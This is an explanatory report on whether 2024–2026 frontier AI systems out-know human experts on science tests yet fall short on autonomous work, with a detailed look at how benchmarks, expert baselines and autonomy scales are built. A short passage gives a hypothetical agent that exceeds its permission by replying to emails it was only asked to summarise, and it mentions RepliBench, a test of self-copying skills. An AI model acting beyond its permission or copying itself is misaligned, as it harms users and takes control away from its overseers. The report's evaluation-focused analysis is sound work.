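# Are frontier AI systems more knowledgeable than experts but less autonomous? The evidence from 2024–2025 systems, and how each is measured

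## What the claim says, and what "knowledge" and "autonomy" mean

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date, together with the software they run in. Most of them rely on a large language model, a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text until it can continue any passage plausibly, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. People who tested the frontier systems of 2024 and 2025 often concluded that the systems knew more than human experts but could not do an expert's job without supervision.

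The two halves of the claim have different consequences. A system with more knowledge than experts can help a chemist, but it can also help someone with no training in chemistry who wants to poison people. A system that works alone can take over somebody's job or do damage while nobody is watching.

### Who has made the claim

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, makes both halves of the claim. METR wrote that frontier models beat experts on most exam-style problems at a fraction of the cost, but that even the best of them could not carry out substantive projects by themselves or reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. Its explanation was that the systems often seemed to have the knowledge each step required but to fail at stringing many steps together.

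The half about knowledge has had louder advocates. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model o1, said it exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on a set of physics, biology and chemistry problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told a briefing that GPT-5 felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert".

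The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with no model to sell, which makes it a more reliable source. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that AI models have "far surpassed PhD-level experts on some domain-specific expertise" in chemistry and biology, with scores up to 60% above the experts' on open-ended questions. The matching headline in AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* omits the word "some". Under that headline, AISI makes the claim for biology, describes chemistry as fast catching up, and adds that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that a PhD researcher gives. These claims differ greatly in strength, because OpenAI's statement about o1 and AISI's about its own tests each rest on a score that somebody could check, while Altman was reporting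 an impression.

For the other half the plainest evidence came from people who gave AI systems whole jobs to do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected real projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. They then had human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the one a professional had produced. Their main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the paid professional's. The best system reached 2.5%, which Mazeika and colleagues called "near the floor", and they themselves set this against the rapid progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning. (The number has aged: The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the best rate eight months later.)

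In its strongest fair form, the claim is that the best systems of 2024 and 2025 outscored qualified people on the same difficult written questions in many specialist fields. However, the systems usually failed to complete a whole piece of skilled professional work to an acceptable standard without help. The claim can be true even though experts did better on some questions and the systems finished many short tasks alone. AISI found a small example in the design of plasmids, the circular pieces of DNA that genetic engineers use. Models could find the necessary sequences in online databases from high-level instructions, but they struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

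### Agents, scaffolds and tests

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The scaffold carries out the model's output, such as a command to open a web page, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, until the task ends or the budget runs out. An agent is a model with tools that let it act, by running code, browsing or sending messages.

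That definition is deliberately broad because the field has no agreed one. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic describes them as systems in which the model directs its own process and its use of tools. A program that sends a model through a fixed series of steps could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

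A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare systems. To compare a system with people, they also need an expert baseline, which is the score that named, qualified people reach on the same tasks under stated conditions. Who counts as qualified varies from test to test. AISI recruited people with doctorates in biology or chemistry, or professionals it considered equivalent, such as someone with four or more years in biosecurity policy. Mazeika and colleagues did not require doctorates. They used freelancers who averaged 2,341 hours of work on the platform Upwork, and they judged finished products, whereas AISI used test scores. So "better than experts" and "worse than experts" may refer to quite different experts.

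A system's score also depends on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to get its best performance through prompts, tools, time and budget. AISI warns that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often lacks the access to train them further, does not give them the maximum computing time and does not always build a scaffold to suit the task. Poor elicitation can lower any score, but testers have more components to set up correctly when they test an agent.

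### What counts as knowledge

In this report, a system "knows" something if it gives right answers about it, and none of the tests depends on whether it has beliefs. Even in this narrow sense, "knowledge" covers different abilities, and a system can have one without another.

A biologist who grows cells uses three kinds of knowledge. She uses recall of facts to remember the temperature at which the cells grow best. She uses reasoning on a set question to work out, from a table of results, which ingredient somebody forgot in an unfamiliar experiment. She uses practical know-how when she opens the incubator, notices that one flask looks wrong, and decides what to save and what to throw away. Whoever wrote the set question has already spotted the problem, written down the relevant facts and made sure that an answer exists, but at the incubator she has to do all that herself.

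The exam-style problems behind the phrase "PhD-level" test recall and reasoning, usually both at once. AISI also wrote troubleshooting questions, some with photographs, about problems a novice would face in following a laboratory protocol (a set of step-by-step instructions), such as identifying colonies in a dish, dealing with contamination, or reading an instrument. It also had models write whole protocols and tried some of them in a real laboratory. These tests come closer to measuring know-how, though a person still had to notice that something was wrong and describe or photograph it. AISI separately tests whether novices can use a model's advice in what it calls human uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

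Calibration, which is how well a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, belongs here too. An adviser who is right half the time and can say which answers are right is often more useful than one who is right slightly more often but always sounds certain.

### Ability, permission and initiative

"Autonomy" is the more treacherous word, because a system can have a great deal of it in one sense and almost none in another.

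Autonomous capability is what a system can finish without human help. METR measures it by the time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. Granted autonomy is how far people let a deployed system act without approval or supervision. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a scheme that ExxonMobil engineers wrote for their own company, compares the difference to office work, where an employee may be able to do something and still have to ask first. The engineers expect most real applications to stay at the lower three of their five levels of permission, where people do the work, give the instructions or supervise each workflow. If they are right, a company's records will show agents working under close human control, however capable the agents are.

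It is less settled whether a system needs more capability to be given more permission. In Zheng and colleagues' procedure, capability is assessed first and sets a ceiling on permission. But they concede that an organisation may give a weak system more freedom within a tightly limited scope. This is surely common; a thermostat, for example, runs without anyone approving each action.

Unsanctioned initiative is action that a system takes beyond what its user asked for or allowed. An agent that is asked to summarise an inbox and also replies to two of the emails has exceeded its permission, and its replies may be bad. A system that is able to do something also won't necessarily try it unasked. AISI says that a perfect score on RepliBench, its benchmark of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, would not show that a model would attempt this spontaneously. The claim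 that frontier systems were "less autonomous" than experts is about capability, so neither an agent overstepping its instructions nor an employer checking every step out of caution is evidence for or against it.

### Two published scales

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. It describes five levels, graded by the role left to the user, and illustrates them all with the same request, model, tools and computer. In the example, a user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

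At level 1 the user is an operator who plans and does the work herself. The agent suggests search queries when she opens a search engine, summarises a report if she asks, and offers code completions when she turns to a dataset. At level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and she edits it, gives the agent the reading and keeps the data analysis for herself. They work in parallel, and she can take over the agent's work at any time.

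At level 3 she becomes a consultant and loses that power. The agent plans and carries out the whole job, and asks her which literature deserves a closer look and whether its references are reliable. She can comment, pause it and request changes. At level 4 she is an approver. The agent shows her its plan without inviting comment, chooses its own datasets, and asks her only for things like a password, an access key or approval of the final report's format. At level 5 she is an observer who submits the request and receives a finished report with figures. She has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

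Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separable from capability, because nothing about the model changes from level 1 to level 5. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator as a tool has high autonomy and little agency.

The argument works for granted autonomy, but it does not show that the five reports would be equally good. Feng and colleagues themselves warn that simple errors can compound over many steps if a user doesn't intervene. Their proposed way of measuring autonomy also depends on capability. They say that reading an agent's code misses how the agent and user interact, so they propose an "assisted evaluation". Testers first run the agent with no help, then add help level by level until it passes a chosen threshold.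 The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. An agent that needs help because its designers built in a stop would get the same grade as one that needs help because it cannot do the next step.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) start from the agent's side, adapting the scale used for self-driving cars into six levels of autonomy. The levels run from A.0, a system that can act only as its principal (the person or system directing it) dictates, to A.5, a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control. Each level combines what the system can do with how closely someone must watch it. At A.2, for instance, it can carry out a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over. The scale has no clear place for a very capable agent whose owner insists on watching it, which is the case Feng and colleagues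 had in mind.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy separately from efficacy (how much an agent can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, gets the same autonomy rating, A.3, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, but the two differ on the other three ratings. METR uses the length of task a system can complete to measure what agents can do alone, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list it as a possible measure of goal complexity. Two authors can therefore agree about what a system does and still disagree about how "autonomous" it is.

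### Which evidence bears on which meaning

Question tests measure recall and reasoning on set questions, and they cover know-how only to the extent that someone can write it down or photograph it. Experiments with human users show whether people can use a model's knowledge, which depends on the people as well as the model. Judged work samples such as the Remote Labor Index require both know-how and autonomous capability, so a failed project does not by itself show which was lacking. Timed tasks and long trials measure autonomous capability more directly. Records of deployed agents show granted autonomy, which depends on law, cost and people's willingness to take risks as much as on what the agents can do. Incident reports are the main source on unsanctioned initiative in real use, but they cannot show how often it happens, because nobody files a report when an agent stays within its instructions.

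## Question tests taken by both models and experts

The evidence that frontier systems know more than specialists comes mainly from tests in which both answered the same written questions. The specialists' scores are often much lower than outsiders would expect, because test makers discard the easy questions. A competent biologist might get only 40% right on such a test, and a model that outscores her may still get many questions wrong. The size of a model's lead also depends on how much time the specialists had and what they could look up.

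### GPQA and its Diamond subset

Much of the talk of "PhD-level" AI is based on GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the test, describes its design. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option multiple-choice questions and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. Highly skilled people from other fields got only 34% right, despite having unrestricted web access for more than half an hour on average. Guessing would have got 25%. People who held a PhD in the relevant field, or were studying for one, got 65%, or 74% if the questions they later recognised as flawed are excluded.

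Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page from an open collection of ready-made AI tests, includes a sample question about two quantum states that each last for a tiny fraction of a second. The shorter a state lasts, the less sharply defined its energy is. The test-taker must pick, from four energy differences, the one large enough to tell the two states apart. Anyone who remembers the relation between lifetime and energy can calculate the uncertainty in each state's energy in a line of arithmetic and choose the only option that exceeds it, but someone who has never learned that relation will struggle even to know what to search for.

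Most published scores use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Diamond includes a question only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. Those experts can't provide a fair human score for the subset, because their correct answers helped determine which questions it includes. OpenAI's claim about o1 is also based on Diamond. Testers now usually quote an expert score of 69.7% for Diamond.

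*FrontierScience*, a paper from OpenAI by Wang, Lin and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the test came out in November 2023, against 70% for the experts, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, reports that several models had matched experts in biology by April 2025.

Late-2025 models did not always beat the experts, however. In December 2025 Inspect Evals ran three recent models through Diamond once each. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7%, barely above the experts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 65.2%, below them. Gemini took 70 minutes to finish the test, Claude about five and GPT-5.1 about two. Claude and GPT-5.1 probably did little step-by-step reasoning before answering. If so, weak elicitation explains at least part of their low scores.

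GPQA Diamond is no longer useful for ranking the top models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 92%, a difference of about two questions out of 198. The standard error on Gemini's score (the uncertainty that comes from having so few questions) was 1.8 points, so this gap doesn't show which model is better at science. A model at 92% gets only about 16 questions wrong, and some of those may have faulty answer keys.

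### AISI's open questions in biology and chemistry

AISI relies more on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, partly because a model given four options can find the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) describes how the institute writes these questions and marks the answers, which are usually 100 to 400 words long. For each question, AISI writes guidance on what makes an answer correct, partially correct or incorrect. A language model then marks the answers, because paying specialists to read thousands of them would be too expensive and slow.

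AISI uses one language model to mark another's answers, and checks those marks against human ones. When it tests a system that is much stronger than earlier ones, or comes from an unfamiliar family, it typically has human experts mark 50 of the system's answers for each question set and compares their marks with the automated ones. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report values of 0.75 to 0.90 for finished question sets, and found no sign that a model marked its own answers too leniently. These values suggest that averages over hundreds of answers are reliable, but a fair number of individual marks could still be wrong.

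Low effort can distort the expert scores, and this is harder to check. AISI tried paying people a base rate for each answer and a bonus for each correct one, and found that some typed a brief wrong answer and moved on when a question looked too hard. This lowers the expert score and makes the models look better. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say that hiring people the institute has worked with for a long time helps "somewhat".

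AISI published an early comparison in May 2024, covering five models and over 600 questions. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* reports that the experts had web search and up to an hour. Three of the models did about as well as the experts and one did slightly worse. The fifth gave many answers that were incomplete or only partly right.

The AI Security Institute's trends report gives later figures from two private question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with over 280 open-ended questions. The questions cover general knowledge, experimental design, laboratory techniques and interpreting output from scientific software. The human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model first beat the biology experts at the beginning of 2024.

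AISI doesn't publish the models' scores as percentages of questions right. It gives them relative to the experts, by a calculation that amounts to

relative score = (model's score − experts' score) ÷ experts' score.

A relative score of 0 means that the model has equalled the experts. In biology the best models went from −0.4 in 2022 to +0.6 in 2025. To turn +0.6 back into an ordinary mark, one multiplies the experts' 38% by 1.6, which gives about 61%. The same calculation for 2022 multiplies 38% by 0.6 and gives about 23%. So the best model of 2025 was "60% better than experts" and still missed about two questions in five, while the experts missed about three in five. (Some of the model's misses may have been half right, since AISI's markers can give partial credit.)

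Dividing by the experts' score makes a lead look bigger when the experts did badly. A score of 61% is 60% above the biologists' baseline, but the same score in chemistry would be only 27% above the chemists'. A perfect score would be 108% above the baseline in chemistry and 163% above it in biology. This doesn't make the measure wrong, but readers need to know both baselines to compare two relative scores.

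AISI also reports results for its troubleshooting questions separately. Experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first outscored them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested did. The best scored almost 90% higher than the 44% baseline, or roughly 83% correct, which is a much stronger result than the one for the biology set as a whole.

AISI wrote three groups of questions on troubleshooting from photographs, and experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on them. Until mid-2025, the models' answers were far worse than the advice a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would have given. Some models then overtook the experts, about a year later than they had on troubleshooting from text.

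### The Virology Capabilities Test

A second group of testers found that models overtook experts in biology at almost the same date. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, describes its Virology Capabilities Test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The test is meant to measure practical laboratory knowledge that people pick up from colleagues and rarely find in a textbook. Each question describes a situation in a virology laboratory and is about what went wrong or what to do next. Sixty-eight virologists, with nearly six years of research experience on average, submitted over 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed these without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image.

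The virologists averaged 22.1%, even though SecureBio gave them only questions in areas they had named as their strengths. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the same questions. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and beat 75% of them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. *Reasoning4Sciences* adds that the best model's score more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025.

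Much of the difference between the experts' 22% and the 65% on GPQA probably comes from the form of the questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a form common in biology tests of this type, called multiple response, in which the person or model sees between four and ten statements and has to identify every true one. With four statements there are 16 possible answers, so a guesser would be right about 6% of the time, and with ten there are 1,024. The experts in that study had 15 to 30 minutes for a question they hadn't seen before, and could use anything except language models and colleagues.

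The ban on consulting colleagues matters because people in real laboratories ask each other for help. SecureBio points out that several virologists agreed on the official answer to each question. It thinks models did better because they have absorbed scattered advice from a great many specialists, while single experts are worse than it had expected at finding the answer their field would agree on. If so, a model beats an individual virologist for much the same reason that a group of virologists would. That is plausible, but SecureBio did not test a group of virologists who could confer.

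In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every virologist who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. Later models can't rank any higher against the virologists, but the test can still be used to compare models with each other, because GPT-5.5 got nearly half the questions wrong.

### A laboratory test that the experts won

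Experts outscored models on at least one such test in 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) reports results on 108 open questions about laboratory protocols. For each question, OpenAI inserted a serious error into a published protocol, described what happened when somebody followed it, and asked how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the same test. The median scientist scored 42%, and the group's consensus scored 54%. The best model in the comparison, o3, scored below both.

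In the same document, o3 and all the other models scored above the human average of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. So o3 outscored specialists on one set of troubleshooting questions and scored below them on another. The questions and the specialists both differed, and we can't tell from the results which mattered more. But the results are evidence against the general claim that 2025 models were better than experts at troubleshooting failed experiments. The scientists' results also show how much the choice of baseline matters, because a model at 50% would have scored above the median scientist but below the consensus.

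The table sets the main comparisons side by side, with the relative lead worked out in AISI's way for all of them.

| Test | Experts | Best model reported for 2024–2025 | Lead relative to experts | Share the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 70% | 92% (GPT-5.2) | 31% | 8% |
| AISI biology | 38% | about 61% | 60% | 39% |
| AISI biology troubleshooting | 44% | about 83% | almost 90% | 17% |
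| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | 43.8% (o3) | 98% | 56% |
| OpenAI's protocol questions | 42% (median) | below 42% (o3) | none | over 58% |

o3's lead over the virologists is approximate because it answered all the questions and each virologist answered only some. Even so, the model with the biggest lead over experts got more than half of its test wrong, while the model with the smallest lead got almost everything right.

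### Humanity's Last Exam

As models neared the maximum score on GPQA, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, set out to make a much harder test. They describe the result, Humanity's Last Exam, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It has 2,500 questions from over a hundred subjects, and 41% of them are in mathematics. About a quarter of all the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. Another requires translating a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script.

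Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, contributed questions, with prizes of up to $5,000 for the best. Before anyone could submit a question, the organisers tried it on several frontier models and rejected it if the models got it right. About 70,000 attempts produced some 13,000 questions that the models got wrong, and human reviewers cut these down to the final set.

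This filtering guaranteed low initial scores: GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. "Humanity's Last Exam" warns that small changes near zero mean little, since a model can get a question wrong during the filtering and right later by luck. Models released after the exam did better, with Gemini 2.5 Pro reaching 21.6% and GPT-5 25.3%, though their developers could have seen the public questions before release.

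Web access also helped. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's deep research, an agent that runs on o3 and searches the web for up to half an hour, had scored 26.6% on an earlier version of the exam with over 3,000 questions, compared with roughly 9% for the best previous models. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) records that the organisers later looked for questions a model could answer only with search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

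None of these scores shows whether a model knows more than an expert, because the exam has no comparable human score. A classicist could perhaps translate the inscription but would have no idea about the hummingbird, while a thousand specialists each answering their own questions would get nearly everything right. One person taking the whole exam would surely do very badly, so a model that scored 25% had probably already outscored any individual, though it remained far behind the contributors as a group. The "expert level" in the paper's title describes who wrote the questions. The paper says that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers but would not by itself suggest an ability to do research autonomously.

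In September 2026 the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. Subtracting GPT-5's 25.3% from these scores would not measure a year's progress, because the question sets differ. But HLE-Diamond still separates models very well, with published scores as low as 8.8%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

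### Olympiad problems and research problems

FrontierScience, an OpenAI test that Wang and colleagues introduced late in 2025, combines two kinds of scientific question. For its Olympiad part, 42 former medallists and national coaches wrote problems in the style of the international science olympiads for school students. Each problem has one short answer, usually a number or a formula. For its Research part, 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote problems that might come up during a research project. A researcher should need at least three to five hours to solve each one. The published version has 100 Olympiad problems and 60 Research problems.

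GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad problems and 25% on the Research problems. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the Olympiad problems. GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months before GPT-5.2, also scored 25% on the Research problems.

Some of the gap between 77% and 25% comes from the marking. GPT-5 marks each Research answer out of ten against a list of requirements that the problem's author wrote. Only answers with seven or more points count as successes, so six points count the same as zero. Wang and colleagues expect these marks to be noisier than a simple check of a number. They also discarded or rewrote problems that OpenAI's own models did well on, so they expect both parts to be somewhat unfair to those models.

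I still expect a real difference to remain after allowing for all this. An Olympiad problem supplies every quantity the solver needs and has a single answer. In a Research problem, the solver has to choose an approach, and the marks depend on the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. However, the pass mark is based on the scientists' own idea of a good solution rather than on scores from other scientists taking the test. A 25% success rate is low, but without such scores nobody can say how far below a specialist's it is.

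## What an expert comparison on a question test can show

Outscoring experts on a question test shows that a model knows more than they do only if several conditions hold. The experts must have been suitable and made a proper effort. The answer key must be right, and the model must not have seen the questions during training. The scoring must also reflect what people mean by knowledge, which usually includes recognizing what one doesn't know. Published tests have fallen short on each of these points, so it helps to estimate how much of a model's lead each fault could explain.

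### Who the experts were

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues observe in *Position* (2026) that AI researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved once the best system, working alone, beats a human baseline. Researchers do not agree on which humans to use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether people and models can predict the results of experiments, uses specialists, 74.4% of them with doctorates, and gives each one tasks in their own field. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in planning AI experiments, has a much tougher baseline. Its 24 experts each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field before they began. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counts.

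Counting only the best answer to each question can raise the experts' score a lot. Suppose three specialists each get 40% of a test right, independently of one another. All three would fail on about 22% of the questions (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so at least one would be right on the other 78%. A model that scores 60% would beat each specialist but fall well short of the group's 78%. Real specialists share many gaps, and a group also has to recognise which member is right. That probably explains why the scientists who took OpenAI's protocol test rose only from a median of 42% to a consensus of 54%. The average specialist's score is the relevant comparison for choosing between a model and a consultant, while the group's score is relevant to whether a model could replace a laboratory's combined expertise.

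Even for a single test, people quote different expert scores. On GPQA Diamond, testers often use 69.7%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page that ranks current models, gives 65%, which is the experts' score on the full GPQA set. LabIndex, a catalogue of benchmarks, gives 81.3% for the experts who checked the Diamond questions. That figure overstates the experts' accuracy because their answers helped select the questions. It is below 100%, so the test's makers must have kept some questions that a checker got wrong. The choice of expert score affects how many models from 2024 and 2025 count as beating the experts. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran its own Diamond tests on eight developers' leading models, seven beat 65%, six beat 69.7% and only three beat 81.3%.

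Test conditions can matter as much as the choice of people. In one study of diagnosis, 21 physicians averaged 20% on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while an AI system made by Microsoft scored between 80% and 85.5%. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that the physicians were generalists who were not allowed to search for information or consult colleagues, and that the researchers had ties to Microsoft. The cases were also extreme. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the system compares with a specialist who can look things up.

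Readers can correct for such conditions only if they know about them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for what AI developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. Under this standard, developers should report how many experts took part, their fields and qualifications, and how the testers recruited them. Developers should also report how much time the experts had and used, what they could look up, what reward they had for trying hard, and how their test differed from the model's. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly motivated group will produce a low baseline and make a model look more dangerous than it is.

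They also want an uncertainty range on the human score. In their hypothetical example, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model scoring 70% would be eight points ahead of that average, but the lead could still be due to chance in which 15 people took the test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against this standard, which was published after the reports. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report included an example question, a full account of how the testers had prompted and equipped the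 model, or a statement of what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.

The Gemini report also left out human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level on three more, but one of those human scores came from a harder version of the test than the model had taken. The same problem affects o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI had o3 pick one correct option per question, and it scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later ran both models on the version its virologists had taken, which requires selecting every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44%, o1 scored 35%, and the virologists averaged 22.1%. Comparing the virologists' average with OpenAI's figure would give o3 a lead of 37 points, but its lead on the same version was about 22.

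Reporting gaps also appear outside developers' safety tests. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviews research papers in which people judge long texts written by models. Of these papers, 23% omit the number of judges, and none of those that report a sample size used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how many cases a study needs to detect a difference.

Better baselines would shrink many of the models' leads but probably wouldn't remove the largest ones. When the formats were matched, o3 still scored about twice as high as the virologists.

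### Errors in the answer key

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes three faults that make a question invalid. The wording may be ambiguous, the official answer may be wrong, or the marking software may reject a right answer because of its format. For example, the answer keys for some mathematics questions in the study treat percentage growth as if it added the same amount every year.

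Having experts recheck every question is too expensive, so researchers use statistics to pick out the suspicious ones. Models that do well on the rest of the test should also tend to do well on a sound question. If they don't, the question may be faulty. An expert who checked 50 questions flagged this way found 16 faulty ones that earlier reviewers had missed.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions on which weak models guess almost at random while strong models agree on the same option, which the answer key marks wrong. The key may be wrong on these questions, but the flags don't prove it, because the strong models may have fallen for plausible wrong options that the question writers deliberately included.

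Expert reviews of Diamond have found few faults. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had 20 validators, 17 with relevant doctorates, check the worked solutions. It marked 7 of the 198 questions as unreliable based on the validators' disagreements with the question writers. LabIndex reports a higher estimate from Epoch AI, that about 8% of the questions (about 16) may be invalid.

Even 16 bad questions wouldn't erase the lead that the best models of 2025 have over the experts. Epoch AI measured GPT-5 at 84.5%, or about 167 right answers, and the experts' 69.7% amounts to 138. In the case most favourable to the experts, GPT-5 got credit for all 16 bad questions and the experts for none. Without those questions, GPT-5 has 151 out of 182, or 83%, and the experts have 138, or 76%, which cuts GPT-5's lead by about half. Claude Opus 4.1, which Epoch AI measured at 73.2%, would drop to 71% and lose its small lead.

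Faulty questions also limit how high a score can go. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a test on UK public health guidance, is unusual in publishing this limit. Reviewers checked 800 of its questions and estimated that 5.5% of the full set were ambiguous or invalid. Most of the faulty questions had two equally good options, so a well-informed model should match the key on about half of them. This puts the highest realistic score at about 97%.

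The same reasoning gives a limit of about 96% for Diamond if 16 of its questions each have two defensible answers. The best models of 2026 already score about that high. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 95.45%, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. A score of 99% would more likely come from memorising the answer key than from greater knowledge of science.

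Humanity's Last Exam has far more errors in some subjects. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of those agents and independent experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the 321 official answers and supported about half, while the rest depended on interpretation. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, but scientists have made only five atoms of it and expect it to be a solid.

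The organisers' filter explains much of this. It rejected any question that models got right, but a model that correctly answers a question with a faulty key is marked wrong, so the question passes. If just 5% of the 70,000 attempted questions had carried a wrong official answer, and all of them had passed the filter, 3,500 of the 13,000 remaining questions (27%) would have been faulty. Human reviewers then had to find the faulty questions, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

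The organisers responded by running their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, so the higher estimates depend partly on how much disagreement counts as an error.

These mistakes make models look less knowledgeable than they are. If a fifth of the answer key is wrong, a chemist who answered every question correctly would score only about 80%. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, also contained errors. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, correcting them raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly unchanged.

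### Questions the model may have seen

A model's training text may include published test questions with their answers, which researchers call contamination. A contaminated model can score well by reproducing those answers.

Researchers can look for contamination by asking a model for something it couldn't work out from the question. Margondai and colleagues describe an example from SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing bugs in real software projects. Given only a bug's description, models identified the faulty file far more often for projects in the test than for other projects, which suggests they remembered the test's projects. Testers can also keep some questions secret and see whether scores drop on them. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set for this purpose, according to Scale AI.

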